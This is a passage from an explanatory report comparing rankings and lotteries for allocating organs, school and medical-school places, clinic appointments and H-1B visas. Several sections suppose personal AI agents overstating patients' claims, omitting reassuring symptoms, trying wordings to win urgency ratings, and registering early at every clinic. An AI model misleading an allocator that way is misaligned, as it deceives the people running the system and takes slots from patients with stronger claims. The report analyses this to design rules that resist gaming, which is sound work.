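Repeated ranking also doesn't help a group that the rules put last. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that British rules placed children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and that children waited five times as long. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority from the following week.

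### The luck of which organ arrives

Nobody knows which organ will become available next, or whom it will suit. Suppose each organ has a 40 per cent chance of suiting each of Ada, Ben and Cleo, independently of the others. If the agent always gives it to the highest-ranked patient it suits, Ada has a 40 per cent chance of getting the next organ, Ben 24 per cent and Cleo 14 per cent. Of the organs that go to one of the three, Ada gets 51 per cent, Ben 31 and Cleo 18, almost the same as in the weighted lottery. The similarity is a coincidence, because these chances depend on the order of the patients' claims and not on their strengths. But the example shows that a ranking can leave Cleo with a real chance.

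*Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) analyses a larger model of this kind, in which patients and organs arrive at random, organs perish and some patients leave the list. Every outcome a planner can achieve in this model is a mixture of fixed rankings. To shift some chance of an organ from one group to another, a planner can therefore keep ranking patients and vary which ranking applies, as the British liver scheme does with its two lists.

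Okada also finds that merging regional lists wastes fewer organs. But luck plays a smaller part when the list is longer. With ten patients ranked above her, Cleo's chance of getting the next organ would fall to about 1 in 400, unless hospitals turned it down for some of the others.

This natural lottery isn't fair either. Like alphabetical tie-breaking, it has a known bias, in this case against patients who are hard to match. If only 10 per cent of organs suited Ada, she would have a 10 per cent chance of getting the next one, compared with 36 per cent for Ben and 22 per cent for Cleo, even though her claim is the strongest. Extra points for rare biology wouldn't help her, because she is already first and such points help only patients whom others outrank.

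A patient's luck also depends on the hospital. A large study of American kidney transplants found a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients got one. *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) describes a patient who flew across the country three years after her accident to join another hospital's list and had a transplant within weeks. Patients who can't travel, or don't know to ask about other lists, don't have that option.

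Some patients have no chance of receiving an organ and don't know it. HRSA (2025) relayed a report that an audit had found four heart patients whose records accepted only donors aged 98 or 99, so they could expect no offers. A lottery would not have helped them, because the same filter would have removed them before the draw. Whatever rule an allocating agent uses, it should look for people who never appear on any list of candidates.

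### The practical case against a draw

In the kidney dilemmas that researchers put to people and language models, the organ goes to whoever the respondent picks. Real hospitals refuse some offers, and the search for a recipient can take too long. Neergaard reports that about one in five donated organs in the United States goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time. A computer can draw a name instantly, but a national draw could scatter the first offers among many hospitals, as the new lung score seems to have done, and staff would then have to make more calls before one accepted. A draw between patients with close scores at the same hospital would add no calls.

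Matching is a stronger objection, because the same liver may help one patient far more than another, and a draw that ignores the donor would often send it to the wrong one. Tickets would have to change with every organ, as the scores already do, and with the patient's condition, because someone who was stable when the hospital issued the tickets may be close to death when the organ arrives. British rules put super-urgent liver patients ahead of everyone else and rank them by waiting time, since any of them could die after losing a draw.

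The shortage of time may ease for some organs. NHS Blood and Transplant is piloting 15 centres that pump oxygenated fluid through donated organs while doctors test them. British Liver Trust's *New Pilot Assessment and Recovery Centres could save hundreds of lives* (2026) estimates that the centres could allow 200 more liver transplants a year. Extra hours would make it easier to find another patient after a refusal, whether a ranking or a lottery chose the first one.

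## School and university places: combining chance with priorities and preferences

Pupils applying to secondary school may each prefer a different school, whereas patients who need a kidney all want the same thing. An allocator of school places has to decide who goes where as well as who gets a place, so it has to ask applicants which schools they prefer. Some may misreport their preferences if they think it will get them a better place.

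### How a random number places a pupil

New York and Amsterdam have both used a rule called deferred acceptance. Each pupil lists schools in order of preference. Each school sorts its applicants into priority groups, such as pupils with a brother or sister already there, and a random number settles the order within each group. *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities* (2026) describes the steps. Every pupil first applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to the next school on their lists, which compares them with the pupils it already holds and may reject some of those. Offers become final only when no rejected pupil has a school left to try.

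Suppose two schools, North and South, have one place each. Finn and Grace prefer North, and Hugo prefers South, but each would accept either school. Grace has priority at South because her sister goes there. Nobody has priority at North.

| Order of random numbers, best first | Finn | Grace | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finn, Grace, Hugo | North | South | none |
| Finn, Hugo, Grace | North | South | none |
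| Grace, Finn, Hugo | South | North | none |
| Grace, Hugo, Finn | none | North | South |
| Hugo, Grace, Finn | none | North | South |
| Hugo, Finn, Grace | none | South | North |

In the second row, North keeps Finn and rejects Grace. She then applies to South, which drops Hugo for her even though his lottery number is better. Hugo tries North and loses to Finn. Grace always gets a place, while Finn and Hugo each miss out half the time. The priority group works like a ranking rule, and chance decides only among applicants in the same group, much as in a near-tie lottery.

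In the last row, Grace has South and Hugo has North, though each would rather have the other's place. If they swapped, Finn could object that Grace had got into North although his number was better than hers. Deferred acceptance never leaves anyone with that complaint, so it sometimes rules out a swap that both pupils would welcome.

The rule is also strategy-proof, meaning no pupil can get a better place by giving a false list. Grace risks nothing by trying North first, because if North rejects her, South won't yet have permanently assigned its place. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) proves that no strategy-proof rule can make some pupils better off than deferred acceptance with the same tie-break does without making others worse off.

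### One number or a separate number for each school

A city can give each pupil one random number that counts at every school, or a separate number for each school. If Grace had no sister at South, each pupil would have a one-in-three chance of getting no place under either system. But an average of 1.67 of the three pupils would get their first choice with one number, compared with 1.33 with separate numbers. With separate numbers, one draw in six would give two pupils each the place the other wanted. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) also finds, in a much more general model, that more students get their first choice with a single number, and that the total number placed is the same under both systems if everyone lists every school.

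If all schools use the same lottery number, a pupil with a bad number is at a disadvantage at every school. Suppose four popular schools each reject the worse half of the numbers. With a single number, half of all pupils would be rejected by all four schools, but with a separate number for each school, only one in sixteen would. The real difference would be smaller, because more pupils would reach the later schools and push up the number needed to get in. The three clinics that share a ranking have the same problem, except that their ranking is based on a score instead of luck.

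Pupils in Amsterdam can end up at schools far down their preference lists. The researcher Mayesha Tasnim, interviewed by van den Beukel in *UvA-promovendus*, explains that the city has about 65 secondary schools and that a handful are very popular. A pupil with a bad lottery number may find their first choice full, and then lose their second, third and fourth to pupils with better numbers. In 2017 some pupils ended up at the school they had ranked eighteenth. Tasnim also says that two pupils can each land at the school the other wanted. A single lottery number per pupil can't cause that by itself, so it must come from priorities or some other feature of the system.

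The association of school boards responded by guaranteeing that pupils on the more academic tracks who list twelve schools will get a place at one of them. If the draw leaves a pupil without a place, the association phones the schools at the top of that pupil's list and asks them to add one. The guarantee gives parents a reason to list the few schools they want most, followed by very popular ones where their child probably won't get a place, in the hope of triggering it. According to Tasnim's thesis, the guarantee would fail if 60 per cent of parents did this.

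Tasnim compared the draw with another algorithm that could put every pupil in one of their top four schools but isn't strategy-proof either. When Tasnim explained the possible strategies and their risks to Amsterdam parents, most were cautious about using them. An allocator might therefore accept a rule that people could manipulate in theory, if few of them would. This argument is weaker if personal agents fill in the lists, because software can work out an advantageous false list for every child.

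### Choosing in random order

*Credibility in school choice* (2026) notes that when each pupil has a single lottery number and there are no priority groups, deferred acceptance gives the same result as letting pupils choose in the order of their numbers. The first pupil takes the place they like best, the second takes the best of what is left, and so on. Economists call this random serial dictatorship. The second round of New York's high-school admissions worked this way, according to *Trade-offs in School Choice* (2014).

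The economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin showed in 2001 that this rule can give everyone worse chances of getting places they prefer than another lottery would. They proposed the probabilistic serial rule instead. *Hybrid Mechanisms* (2013) describes how the probabilistic serial rule treats each place as if it were divisible. Everyone starts "eating" their favourite place at the same speed. When a place is gone, the people eating it move on to their favourite of those that remain. Once each person has eaten a total of one place, their share of each place becomes their chance of getting it.

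In Bogomolnaia and Moulin's example, four people want four places. Ivy and Jack rank them A, B, C, D, while Kim and Leo rank them B, A, D, C. If they choose in random order, Ivy gets A when she goes first (probability 1/4) or second after Kim or Leo (1/6), so her total chance of getting A is 5/12. If she goes second after Jack, she takes B. The first two people always take A and B, so anyone who goes third or fourth gets C or D.

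Under the other rule, Ivy and Jack each eat half of A while Kim and Leo each eat half of B. Ivy and Jack then start eating C, and Kim and Leo start eating D.

| Ivy's or Jack's chance of | Choosing in random order | Probabilistic serial rule |
|---|---|---|
| A (first choice) | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| B (second choice) | 1/12 | 0 |
| C (third choice) | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| D (last choice) | 1/12 | 0 |

Kim and Leo have the same chances of getting their first, second, third and last choices as Ivy and Jack. Everyone therefore has a better chance of getting their first choice, the same chance of getting one of their top two, and no chance of getting their last. Two coin tosses can decide the places, one to determine which of Ivy and Jack gets A and which gets C, and the other to do the same for Kim and Leo with B and D.

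Before the draw, Ivy would gladly exchange her one-in-twelve chance of B for Kim's one-in-twelve chance of A, and Kim would agree. You can't see this waste in any single result, because whenever Ivy gets B, Jack has A and she has nobody to swap with.

The probabilistic serial rule offers these better chances, but it also gives some people a reason to lie. Suppose that Kim and Leo now rank A last, after B, D and C. If Ivy is honest, she gets A or C with equal chances. If she claims to like B best, she eats a third of B before it runs out, then shares what is left of A with Jack. This gives her a one-third chance each of A, B and C. Her chance of A falls from a half to a third, but her chance of getting either A or B rises from a half to two thirds. If she likes B almost as much as A, she does better by lying, while Kim and Leo do worse because their chances of B each fall from a half to a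 third.

Choosing in turn is strategy-proof, meaning that no one can gain by lying, because each person takes the best place left. *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (2020) cites Bogomolnaia and Moulin's proof that, with four or more people, no rule can be strategy-proof, avoid this kind of waste, and give people with identical lists identical chances. With up to three people, choosing in random order meets all three conditions.

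Either rule can also take account of unequal claims. If Ivy had two tickets in the draw for the order of choosing and the others had one each, her chance of A would rise from 42 to 60 per cent. She would still have no reason to lie about which place she wanted, provided her list didn't affect how many tickets she got.

### The Dutch medical lottery

The Netherlands used a weighted lottery to allocate university places for decades, most famously in medicine. Every pupil who finished the academic track of secondary school with the right science subjects was qualified to study medicine, but from 1976 the government limited the number of places. At first all applicants had the same chance, but later those with better exam grades had a better chance. *The returns to medical school in a regulated labor market* (Ketel, Leuven and colleagues, 2013) gives the weights for 1988 to 1999, when applicants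 were placed in six groups by their average grade out of ten. The last column below shows the chances these weights would produce if applicants with a weight of 1 had a 40 per cent chance.

| Average exam grade | Share of applicants | Weight | Chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 or above | 2% | 2.00 | 80% |
| 8.0 to under 8.5 | 5% | 1.50 | 60% |
| 7.5 to under 8.0 | 9% | 1.25 | 50% |
| 7.0 to under 7.5 | 21% | 1.00 | 40% |
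| 6.5 to under 7.0 | 22% | 0.80 | 32% |
| Under 6.5 | 30% | 0.67 | 27% |

The remaining 11 per cent, such as foreign applicants, hadn't taken the national exams and had a weight of 1. The weights fixed the ratios between the groups' admission rates, which drawing tickets one by one would not have done. If a group had more places than applicants, all its applicants got in. A small difference in grades could still move someone into another group, but crossing a boundary changed their chance of admission by a third at most.

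Losers could try again the next year, and 69 per cent of those who lost their first draw did. Almost 72 per cent of first-time applicants eventually got in. Repeated draws therefore partly served the same purpose as points for waiting in organ allocation.

The public turned against the lottery after a girl with an average of 9.6 lost three years in a row. Even with an 80 per cent chance each time, one such pupil in 125 would lose three times in a row, so a lottery that ran for long enough was likely to produce a case like hers. In 1999 the government gave automatic admission to applicants with an average above 8 and limited everyone to three attempts. It kept the weights for the remaining applicants. The result was close to the partial lottery that Jain and colleagues later proposed.

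From 2000, medical schools could choose up to half of their students by their own criteria. *Lessons learned from 15 years of non‐grades‐based selection for medical school* reports that this share grew until the lottery ended with the 2017–2018 intake. *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* (Wouters, Croiset and colleagues, 2018) attributes the change to a feeling that the draw was unfair and a wish for more control over who got in. *Indirecte discriminatie?* (Advalvas, 2026) describes another worry from the time, that a weak student might drop out after a year while a more suitable applicant never got to start.

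The lottery returned six years later. DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, saw signs that the student body had become less diverse without it. Since September 2023, universities have been allowed to use equal or weighted lotteries, select students, or combine the two. By June 2026, three of the eight medical schools admitted everyone by lottery, with equal chances for all qualified applicants. Utrecht filled 80 per cent of its places by lottery and the rest by selection. The other four schools used only selection.

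The University of Groningen's *Framework for admission to fixed quota degree programmes* (2023) gives two reasons for rejecting weighted lotteries. They combine the aim of selection, which is to identify ability, with the aim of an equal lottery, which is to protect equal opportunity, and these aims conflict. They also have the drawbacks of both methods, because applicants must still take tests that may be biased or unreliable and then face a draw that many of them dislike.

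A defender of weighted lotteries would say that they are meant to compromise between two aims. Groningen's complaint about tests is stronger, but it depends on what the weights measure. The old lottery used existing national exam grades, so weighting took almost no extra work. The new law requires weights to rest on at least two criteria, which can't both be grades. A university that wants a weighted lottery must therefore also assess applicants in some other way, after which a draw saves little work. Groningen also had another reason to avoid grades: it has many foreign applicants and no reliable way to compare their marks with Dutch ones.

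### Students chosen by lot and students chosen on merit

While medical schools used both selection and a lottery, applicants whom a school rejected in selection automatically entered the lottery and could still win a place there. Researchers could therefore follow students whom the school had assessed and turned down, which is normally impossible.

*Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students* (Vos, Wouters and colleagues, 2019) covers students who started at one Amsterdam medical school between 2006 and 2009. The selection procedure first scored applicants on their activities and motivation. Those who passed this stage then took a set of academic tests.

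| How the student got in | Number | Degree in three years | Degree in four years | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 416 | 64% | 81% | 7% |
| Rejected after the tests, then won the draw | 57 | 51% | 79% | 4% |
| Rejected before the tests, then won the draw | 169 | 57% | 80% | 8% |
| Withdrew from selection, then won the draw | 42 | 43% | 71% | 17% |
| Entered only the draw | 366 | 52% | 74% | 9% |

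Selected students finished on time more often than those who had entered only the draw. But they didn't do significantly better than the students the school had rejected, so Vos and colleagues think having a demanding procedure mattered more than what it tested, because less committed applicants avoided it. The study may have been too small to rule out some value in the tests, though. Of the two rejected groups combined, 56 per cent finished in three years, compared with 64 per cent of selected students. By the fourth year that gap had nearly closed, and dropout rates didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

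Other studies have had mixed results. *Non-cognitive selected students do not outperform lottery-admitted students in the pre-clinical stage* summarises earlier research at another medical school, where selected students dropped out less and got higher grades in their hospital placements. Wouters and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no difference in grades in many comparisons and an advantage for selected students in some, though the gap seemed to shrink over time. The one consistent result was that students with the best school grades did best at medical school. This is better evidence for the old weights than for the interviews and motivation letters that replaced them.

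Wouters and colleagues also report an estimate that selection raises the success rate from 81.3 to 83.1 per cent, if about 80 per cent of students would succeed anyway and schools accept about 60 per cent of applicants. With the 2,785 places available at the time, that is about 50 more successful students a year. The number of places matters about as much. According to Nieuws.nl's *Meer geneeskundestudenten vanaf 2027, maar minder dan advies* (2026), the government will add 66 medical places in 2027, although its advisers had asked for 346. The 66 places should produce slightly more than 50 extra successful students under either system.

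The gains may be larger in other subjects. In *Student Selection*, Meeuwsen, Kurysheva and colleagues (2025) studied a biomedical degree at Utrecht that used a weighted lottery until 2015 and selection from 2016. The share of students who earned enough credits to continue after the first year rose from 73 to 89 per cent, and the share who finished within four years rose from 62 to 75 per cent. Meeuwsen and colleagues attribute these differences to students' grades, age, sex and whether the course was their first choice. After adjusting for these factors, they still estimated that selection doubled the odds of passing the first year, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The comparison is also between different years, so something else may have changed.

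The lottery seems to have delayed the sorting of students. Among those who returned for the second year, 52 per cent of students admitted by lottery finished in three years, compared with 41 per cent of those admitted by selection. Many of the weaker lottery students had already left before the second year. A university can use the first year to sort students, though this does some harm to those who fail. A hospital has no similar way to test whether it gave a liver to the right patient.

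### Who gets in

An admission rule can affect who gets a place by affecting who applies. At Utrecht, women made up 64 per cent of students admitted by lottery and 73 per cent of those admitted by selection. Most of that difference came from the applicant pool, where women's share rose from 63 to 70 per cent.

The best national evidence comes from *Selection for health professions education leads to increased inequality of opportunity*, which followed three groups of Dutch 16-year-olds, more than 600,000 people in all, to see who went on to study medicine, dentistry, pharmacy or clinical technology. Among those aged 16 in 2008, when a weighted lottery still admitted at least half of students, women and applicants from the wealthiest tenth of families had better odds of getting in. Among those aged 16 in 2015, who faced selection alone, both advantages remained, and applicants with a parent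 in a health profession now had better odds too. Applicants of Turkish, Moroccan, Surinamese or Dutch Caribbean background had 0.72 times the odds of those with no migration background. If an applicant with no migration background had a 50 per cent chance, a similar applicant from these groups would have had about 42 per cent.

Weighting by grades thus didn't make admission independent of wealth, though it seems to have left less room for family connections than selection did. An equal lottery would remove both influences at the point of admission, but it would do little about the larger losses before then. Dutch schools sort children into tracks at 11 or 12, and far fewer children from poorer families reach the academic track. *Inequality of opportunity in selection procedures limits diversity in higher education* also cites an interview study in which no group of applicants favoured a lottery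 of either kind.

### Measuring what a place is worth

A draw for university places also lets researchers measure what a place is worth, just as a draw for the clinic's appointments would. Doctors earn more than most people, but the people who become doctors might have earned a lot anyway. Comparing winners and losers who had the same weight in the draw avoids this problem.

Ketel and colleagues used the Dutch draws from 1988 to 1999 to measure the difference. They couldn't simply compare winners with losers, because many losers got in later and some winners never finished. Suppose 90 per cent of winners and 50 per cent of losers became doctors, and winners earned €4,000 a year more on average. Only 40 in every 100 winners would have become doctors because they won, so their average gain would be €4,000 divided by 0.4, or €10,000 a year.

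Ketel and colleagues found by this method that doctors earned at least 20 per cent more in every year after graduation than they would have earned in their next-best occupation. After 22 years the difference was almost 50 per cent, and longer hours explained little of it. To check whether the difference came from the losers' disappointment instead of the winners' training, they looked at a lottery for a degree that didn't lead to a protected profession, and found that its winners and losers earned the same.

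The income gain didn't vary with school grades, so if an applicant's claim to a place rested on that gain, there would have been no reason to give better pupils better odds. The weights need some other justification, such as the interests of future patients or the idea that hard work at school deserves a reward. The gain was also largest for people who would enter the draw only once, so persistence was a poor guide to who would gain the most.

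Oosterbeek (2020) applies the same idea to oversubscribed elite secondary schools. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether these schools improve pupils' results. A ranking rule allows a similar comparison only between people just above and just below the cut-off. A weighted lottery allows winners and losers to be compared at every level of claim where both outcomes were possible, provided the allocator records each person's chance as well as the result. After the Dutch reform of 1999, all the best pupils got in, so such comparisons were no longer possible for them.

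## Appointments, booking software and weights that can be gamed

Parents can sometimes get their child a better school place by misstating their preferences. People who want appointments also adapt to the rule, and in a queue that means being fast. Suppose the clinic releases its specialist slot online at eight o'clock and Ben's software requests it a tenth of a second later. Ada and Cleo lose the slot before they have typed their names, however strong their claims are.

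### Booking faster than people can

*How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes how scalpers profit by quickly booking free appointments and selling them to people who need them. Buyers paid up to $500 for appointments at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. In China, scalpers sold hospital registration tickets for up to 50 times their official price.

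Identity checks don't stop this. The scalper books slots under invented names, finds customers, then cancels each booking and instantly rebooks the slot in the customer's name. Unsold slots go to waste, so the consulate in Beirut could be fully booked and still have many no-shows. The German Foreign Office tried adding slots and delaying the release of cancelled ones, but scalpers' software still detected reappearing slots first. Releasing slots at unpredictable times could help scalpers even more, because their software checks the website constantly.

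In Hakimov and colleagues' model, a scalper pays a fixed cost to enter the market and then sets a price. In a queue, he does best by taking every slot, because people would have less reason to pay him if they could still get one free. Anyone who values an appointment at more than his price buys from him, and everyone else goes without.

Their alternative is a batch draw. The website collects requests over a period such as a day, accepts only one per identity, and draws lots if there are too few slots. A cancelled slot goes into the next draw, so a scalper can't pass it to a customer. Suppose 100 people request ten slots, and 20 of them have paid a scalper to apply on their behalf. Everyone has a 10 per cent chance, so the 20 gain nothing by paying. If the scalper adds 100 invented names, his customers' chances fall to 5 per cent.

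Hakimov and colleagues tested both systems on 240 people in a Berlin laboratory. In each group, one person played a scalper and five played seekers competing for four appointments. An appointment was worth between 50 and 100 points to a seeker. In half the rounds only three seekers took part, which left one slot spare. Entering the market cost the scalper 150 points a round. The table covers the last five rounds under each condition, when players had some experience. The points for rounds with five seekers account for one seeker having to miss out.

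| System | People seeking four slots | Scalpers who entered | Average points per seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 5 | 79% | 37 |
| Batch draw | 5 | 20.5% | 69 |
| Queue | 3 | 47% | 55 |
| Batch draw | 3 | 7.5% | 74 |

With five seekers, scalpers made an average of 23 points a round in the queue and lost 23 in the batch draw. Every group went through the conditions in the same order, but scalpers returned when the session switched back to the queue, so they weren't just losing interest over time.

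When all four slots went to seekers, scalpers did little to steer slots to the people who valued them most, which is the benefit a maximizer might cite in defense of scalping. Ranked out of five by how much they valued a slot, with 1 the highest, winners averaged 2.88 under the queue and 3.01 under the draw. Outside a laboratory, the people who pay most may simply be richer.

A scalper can still sabotage a draw by flooding it with invented names. Some players did this, although they lost money by it. A clinic can prevent this by accepting requests only from registered patients. The draw also depends on someone checking identities when people arrive. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that a draw probably wouldn't work for large concerts and sports events, where these checks are too burdensome.

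Hagenbach and Kübler (2021), in *Allocation of online appointments*, suggest collecting booking requests in week-long batches for the French offices where foreigners apply for residence permits. Some applicants have had to ask a court to order an appointment, which requires proof that they tried repeatedly to book one. A batch system could give them a record of each attempt.

### When patients have booking agents too

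Personal agents give ordinary patients the speed that only scalpers used to have. They also book in the user's real name, so identity checks don't stop them. In a queue, Ben's agent can follow every rule and still beat patients who phone. If all three patients had agents, the slot would go to whoever had the fastest software or the best connection, regardless of need.

A batch draw removes the advantage of that speed, but it doesn't stop agents from making more requests. If ten patients want a slot, another ten people who would merely find it convenient may also enter the draw through their agents. Each original patient's chance then falls from 10 to 5 per cent. The clinic might need an eligibility threshold that wasn't necessary when requesting a slot took half an hour on the phone. It would also need a separate route for emergencies, because a patient who needs care today can't wait for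 tonight's draw.

Agents could also book at several clinics and fail to cancel the appointments their users don't need. Many clinics already have trouble with missed appointments, and some respond by giving two patients the same slot.

### Who waits when a clinic overbooks

Scheduling software can predict how likely each patient is to turn up, then choose a timetable that limits patients' waiting time and doctors' idle time and overtime. It does best by overbooking the patients least likely to come. If two patients who each have a 90 per cent chance of coming share a slot, both will turn up 81 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance. But a patient from the second pair who comes has a 50 per cent chance of finding the other there too, a risk she wouldn't face if she had the slot to herself.

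*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. It found that standard scheduling methods would make Black patients wait about 30 per cent longer than other patients. Even accurate predictions of missed appointments could have this effect, because the software optimized the schedule as a whole without regard to who did the waiting.

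Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, compare four corrections.

| Correction | Remaining racial gap in waiting | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Make no individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predict without social and economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize waiting for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

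Without individual predictions, there is no basis for giving one patient a worse slot than another, so the software might as well assign slots by lottery. That removes the gap, but at 14 times the cost of setting the software to minimize waiting for the group that waits longest. For this problem, changing the objective seems better than using a lottery. The new objective requires data on patients' race, however. Shanklin and colleagues say the law on such uses is often unclear, though they think American regulators are less likely to object to them in scheduling than in diagnosis.

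The predictions behind the original schedule may also be self-fulfilling. Shanklin and colleagues describe a loop in which patients who miss appointments find care harder to get, or less worth seeking, and so miss more.

### Several registrations for one visa

An agent that replaces a queue with a draw still has to stop people from entering more than once. The American lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, has 85,000 places a year. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026) reports that registrations once passed 780,000, partly because some workers were registered several times. If each registration had a one-in-four chance, a worker with four would have a 68 per cent chance of being selected at least once. But if every worker had four, nobody would gain an advantage and every employer would pay more in fees.

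The government responded by selecting workers by passport instead of by registration, and it raised the registration fee from $10 to $215. Selection by passport works like the batch draw's limit of one request per identity, and a clinic could copy it without charging a fee. A fee would also keep out poor patients with strong claims.

### More entries for higher pay

Until 2026, every worker registered for the H-1B visa lottery had the same chance of selection, roughly 30 per cent on average according to Brown Immigration Law's *Final Rule Imposing Weighted Selection Process for H-1B Lottery* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) replaced this with a lottery weighted by which of four official wage levels the job offer reaches for that occupation. Workers get one entry at Level I and four at Level IV, according to National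 Law Review's *Weighted Odds* (2026).

*美国H-1B新政* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives approximate chances for three of the levels. Nobody can win twice, so four entries give less than four times the chance of one. The last column shows the chance that at least one of a worker's entries succeeds, calculated from Huxiu's range for Level I.

| Wage level | Entries | Chance reported by Huxiu | Chance calculated from Level I |
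|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 15–25% | 15–25% |
| II | 2 | 31–50% | 28–43% |
| III | 3 | Up to nearly 70% | 39–57% |
| IV | 4 | Not given | 49–68% |

The first results suggest that the upper ends are closer to the truth. Huxiu puts the overall chance at almost 40 per cent, and SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, reports that 17.7 per cent of those selected were at Level I. If Level I workers had only a 15 per cent chance, they must have made up about 46 per cent of registrants, and everyone else would have needed an average chance of about 61 per cent, more than even four entries would give. A 25 per cent chance at Level I fits the figures. This is a rough check, because it ignores a separate draw for people with American advanced degrees. An equal lottery among the same registrants would have given everyone about a 40 per cent chance, so the weights seem to have lowered entry-level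 workers' chances by about 15 percentage points.

The main objection to the weighted H-1B rule is that it lowers the chances of workers on entry-level pay, including many recent graduates. The Department of Homeland Security itself expected a "marked decrease" in selections at Level I, the entry-level wage tier. According to Envoy Global's *DHS Final Rule on the Weighted H-1B Cap Selection System*, the department received 2,731 public comments and made no changes.

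Someone who thinks weights should reflect claims has the deeper objection that the rule's policy aim doesn't show that a better-paid worker is owed a better chance. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes that aim, which is to encourage employers to offer higher wages or fill more skilled jobs. Jansen and Wall refused to weight a medicine lottery by ability to pay, and the rule's weights depend on what an employer is willing to pay.

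Total registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600, and the share of selected workers with American advanced degrees rose from 57 to 71.5 per cent. Geo News (2026) reports that the immigration agency took the fall as a sign that "mass, low-wage registration" was over. But the government had also introduced a $100,000 payment for new workers hired from abroad, which Adams and Reese say priced out most high-volume foreign recruitment. Nobody can tell from these totals how much of the change the weights caused. Next year's totals may be no clearer, because the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap.

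Employers can respond to the weights by raising pay, which the department wants and Adams and Reese advise them to consider. They might also look for a job code under which the same salary counts as a higher wage level. To catch false registrations, the government requires a selected worker's later petition to match the registration on details that include the job, the wage level and the passport, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The government therefore has to check these details only for people who win.

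### The same exaggeration under three rules

A clinic's patients can exaggerate their claims much more easily than an employer can raise a salary. Suppose Ben's true claim is still 3, but his agent overstates it while Ada and Cleo report theirs honestly. In the last column, true claims again represent months of good health.

| Rule | Ben's chance if he claims 3 | If he claims 4 | If he claims 6 | Expected months gained if he claims 6 |
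|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 3.62 |
| Equal lottery | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.33 |

Under the ranking rule, a small exaggeration gains nothing and a large one wins the good. Under the weighted lottery, Ben's chance rises a little with every point he adds, so he always has some reason to exaggerate, but Ada keeps a 38 per cent chance even when he doubles his claim. An equal lottery gives him no reason to exaggerate unless there is an eligibility threshold. With a threshold of 3, Cleo could go from no chance to one in three by overstating her claim by one point. The near-tie lottery with a one-point margin has a similar weakness, because Ben would go from no chance to an even chance by claiming 4.

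If Ben's agent doubles his claim, the weighted lottery does more good than ranking. But when everyone is honest, ranking yields five months and the weighted lottery only 3.8. The weighted lottery therefore does more good on average only if Ben's agent doubles his claim more than about two thirds of the time, so a clinic that expects occasional exaggeration would do more good by ranking. If every patient's agent claims the maximum, the scores no longer distinguish between patients, so the weighted lottery becomes an equal lottery and ranking depends on how the clinic breaks ties.

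Checking winners deters exaggeration better under a weighted lottery than under the ranking rule. Suppose the clinic checks some winners before confirming the slot and disqualifies anyone who has exaggerated. In the lottery, Ben's chance of being drawn is 30 per cent if he is honest and 46 per cent if he exaggerates, so exaggerating lowers his chance of getting the slot once the clinic checks more than 35 per cent of winners. Under the ranking rule, he has no chance if he is honest, so he gains by exaggerating unless the clinic checks every winner or adds a further penalty.

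If Ben submits a second request, it has no effect under the ranking rule, but it raises his chance to one half in the equal lottery. In the weighted lottery, it has the same effect as doubling his claim. An equal lottery among eligible patients therefore needs a reliable check on identity, and a weighted lottery also needs a check on the claims.

### Weights that rest on records

The clinic's lottery is easiest to game if its allocating agent decides how many tickets each patient gets by reading free-text requests. A personal agent can call a pain unbearable as easily as it can call it mild. It can also mislead without saying anything false, by listing every alarming symptom and leaving out the reassuring ones. If the clinic's agent reveals how urgent it considers a request before booking, a personal agent could try several wordings and use the one rated most urgent. Patients who write their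 own requests, or whose agents are scrupulous, would be less likely to get appointments than the others.

Tickets should therefore depend on things the clinic can check, such as test results, a recorded diagnosis or a doctor's referral. But a patient with a new and frightening symptom may have nothing in the record to support the request. The clinic could use the free text to decide whom a nurse should call, and let only the nurse's assessment change the number of tickets. Exaggeration would then waste some of the nurse's time, but it wouldn't directly win anyone a slot.

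Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving extra tickets to people with urgent needs, or one ticket for each round a person has waited. The booking system can count those rounds, so nobody can overstate them. But people can start waiting before they need anything. The wait for a rented flat in Stockholm has reached 20 years, and parents there put newborn children on the list. A personal agent could similarly join the waiting list at every clinic in reach before its user needs care. A clinic that gives extra tickets for waiting should therefore count from the date of a doctor's referral rather than the first request.

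## What people and language models choose when they could draw lots

Patients may dislike a clinic's lottery even if it is protected against invented names and exaggerated symptoms, as the Dutch public came to dislike the medical school lottery. Several research groups have asked people how they would allocate vaccines, ventilators and kidneys, and some have put similar questions to language models, the AI systems that many agents run on.

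### Public support for an equal lottery

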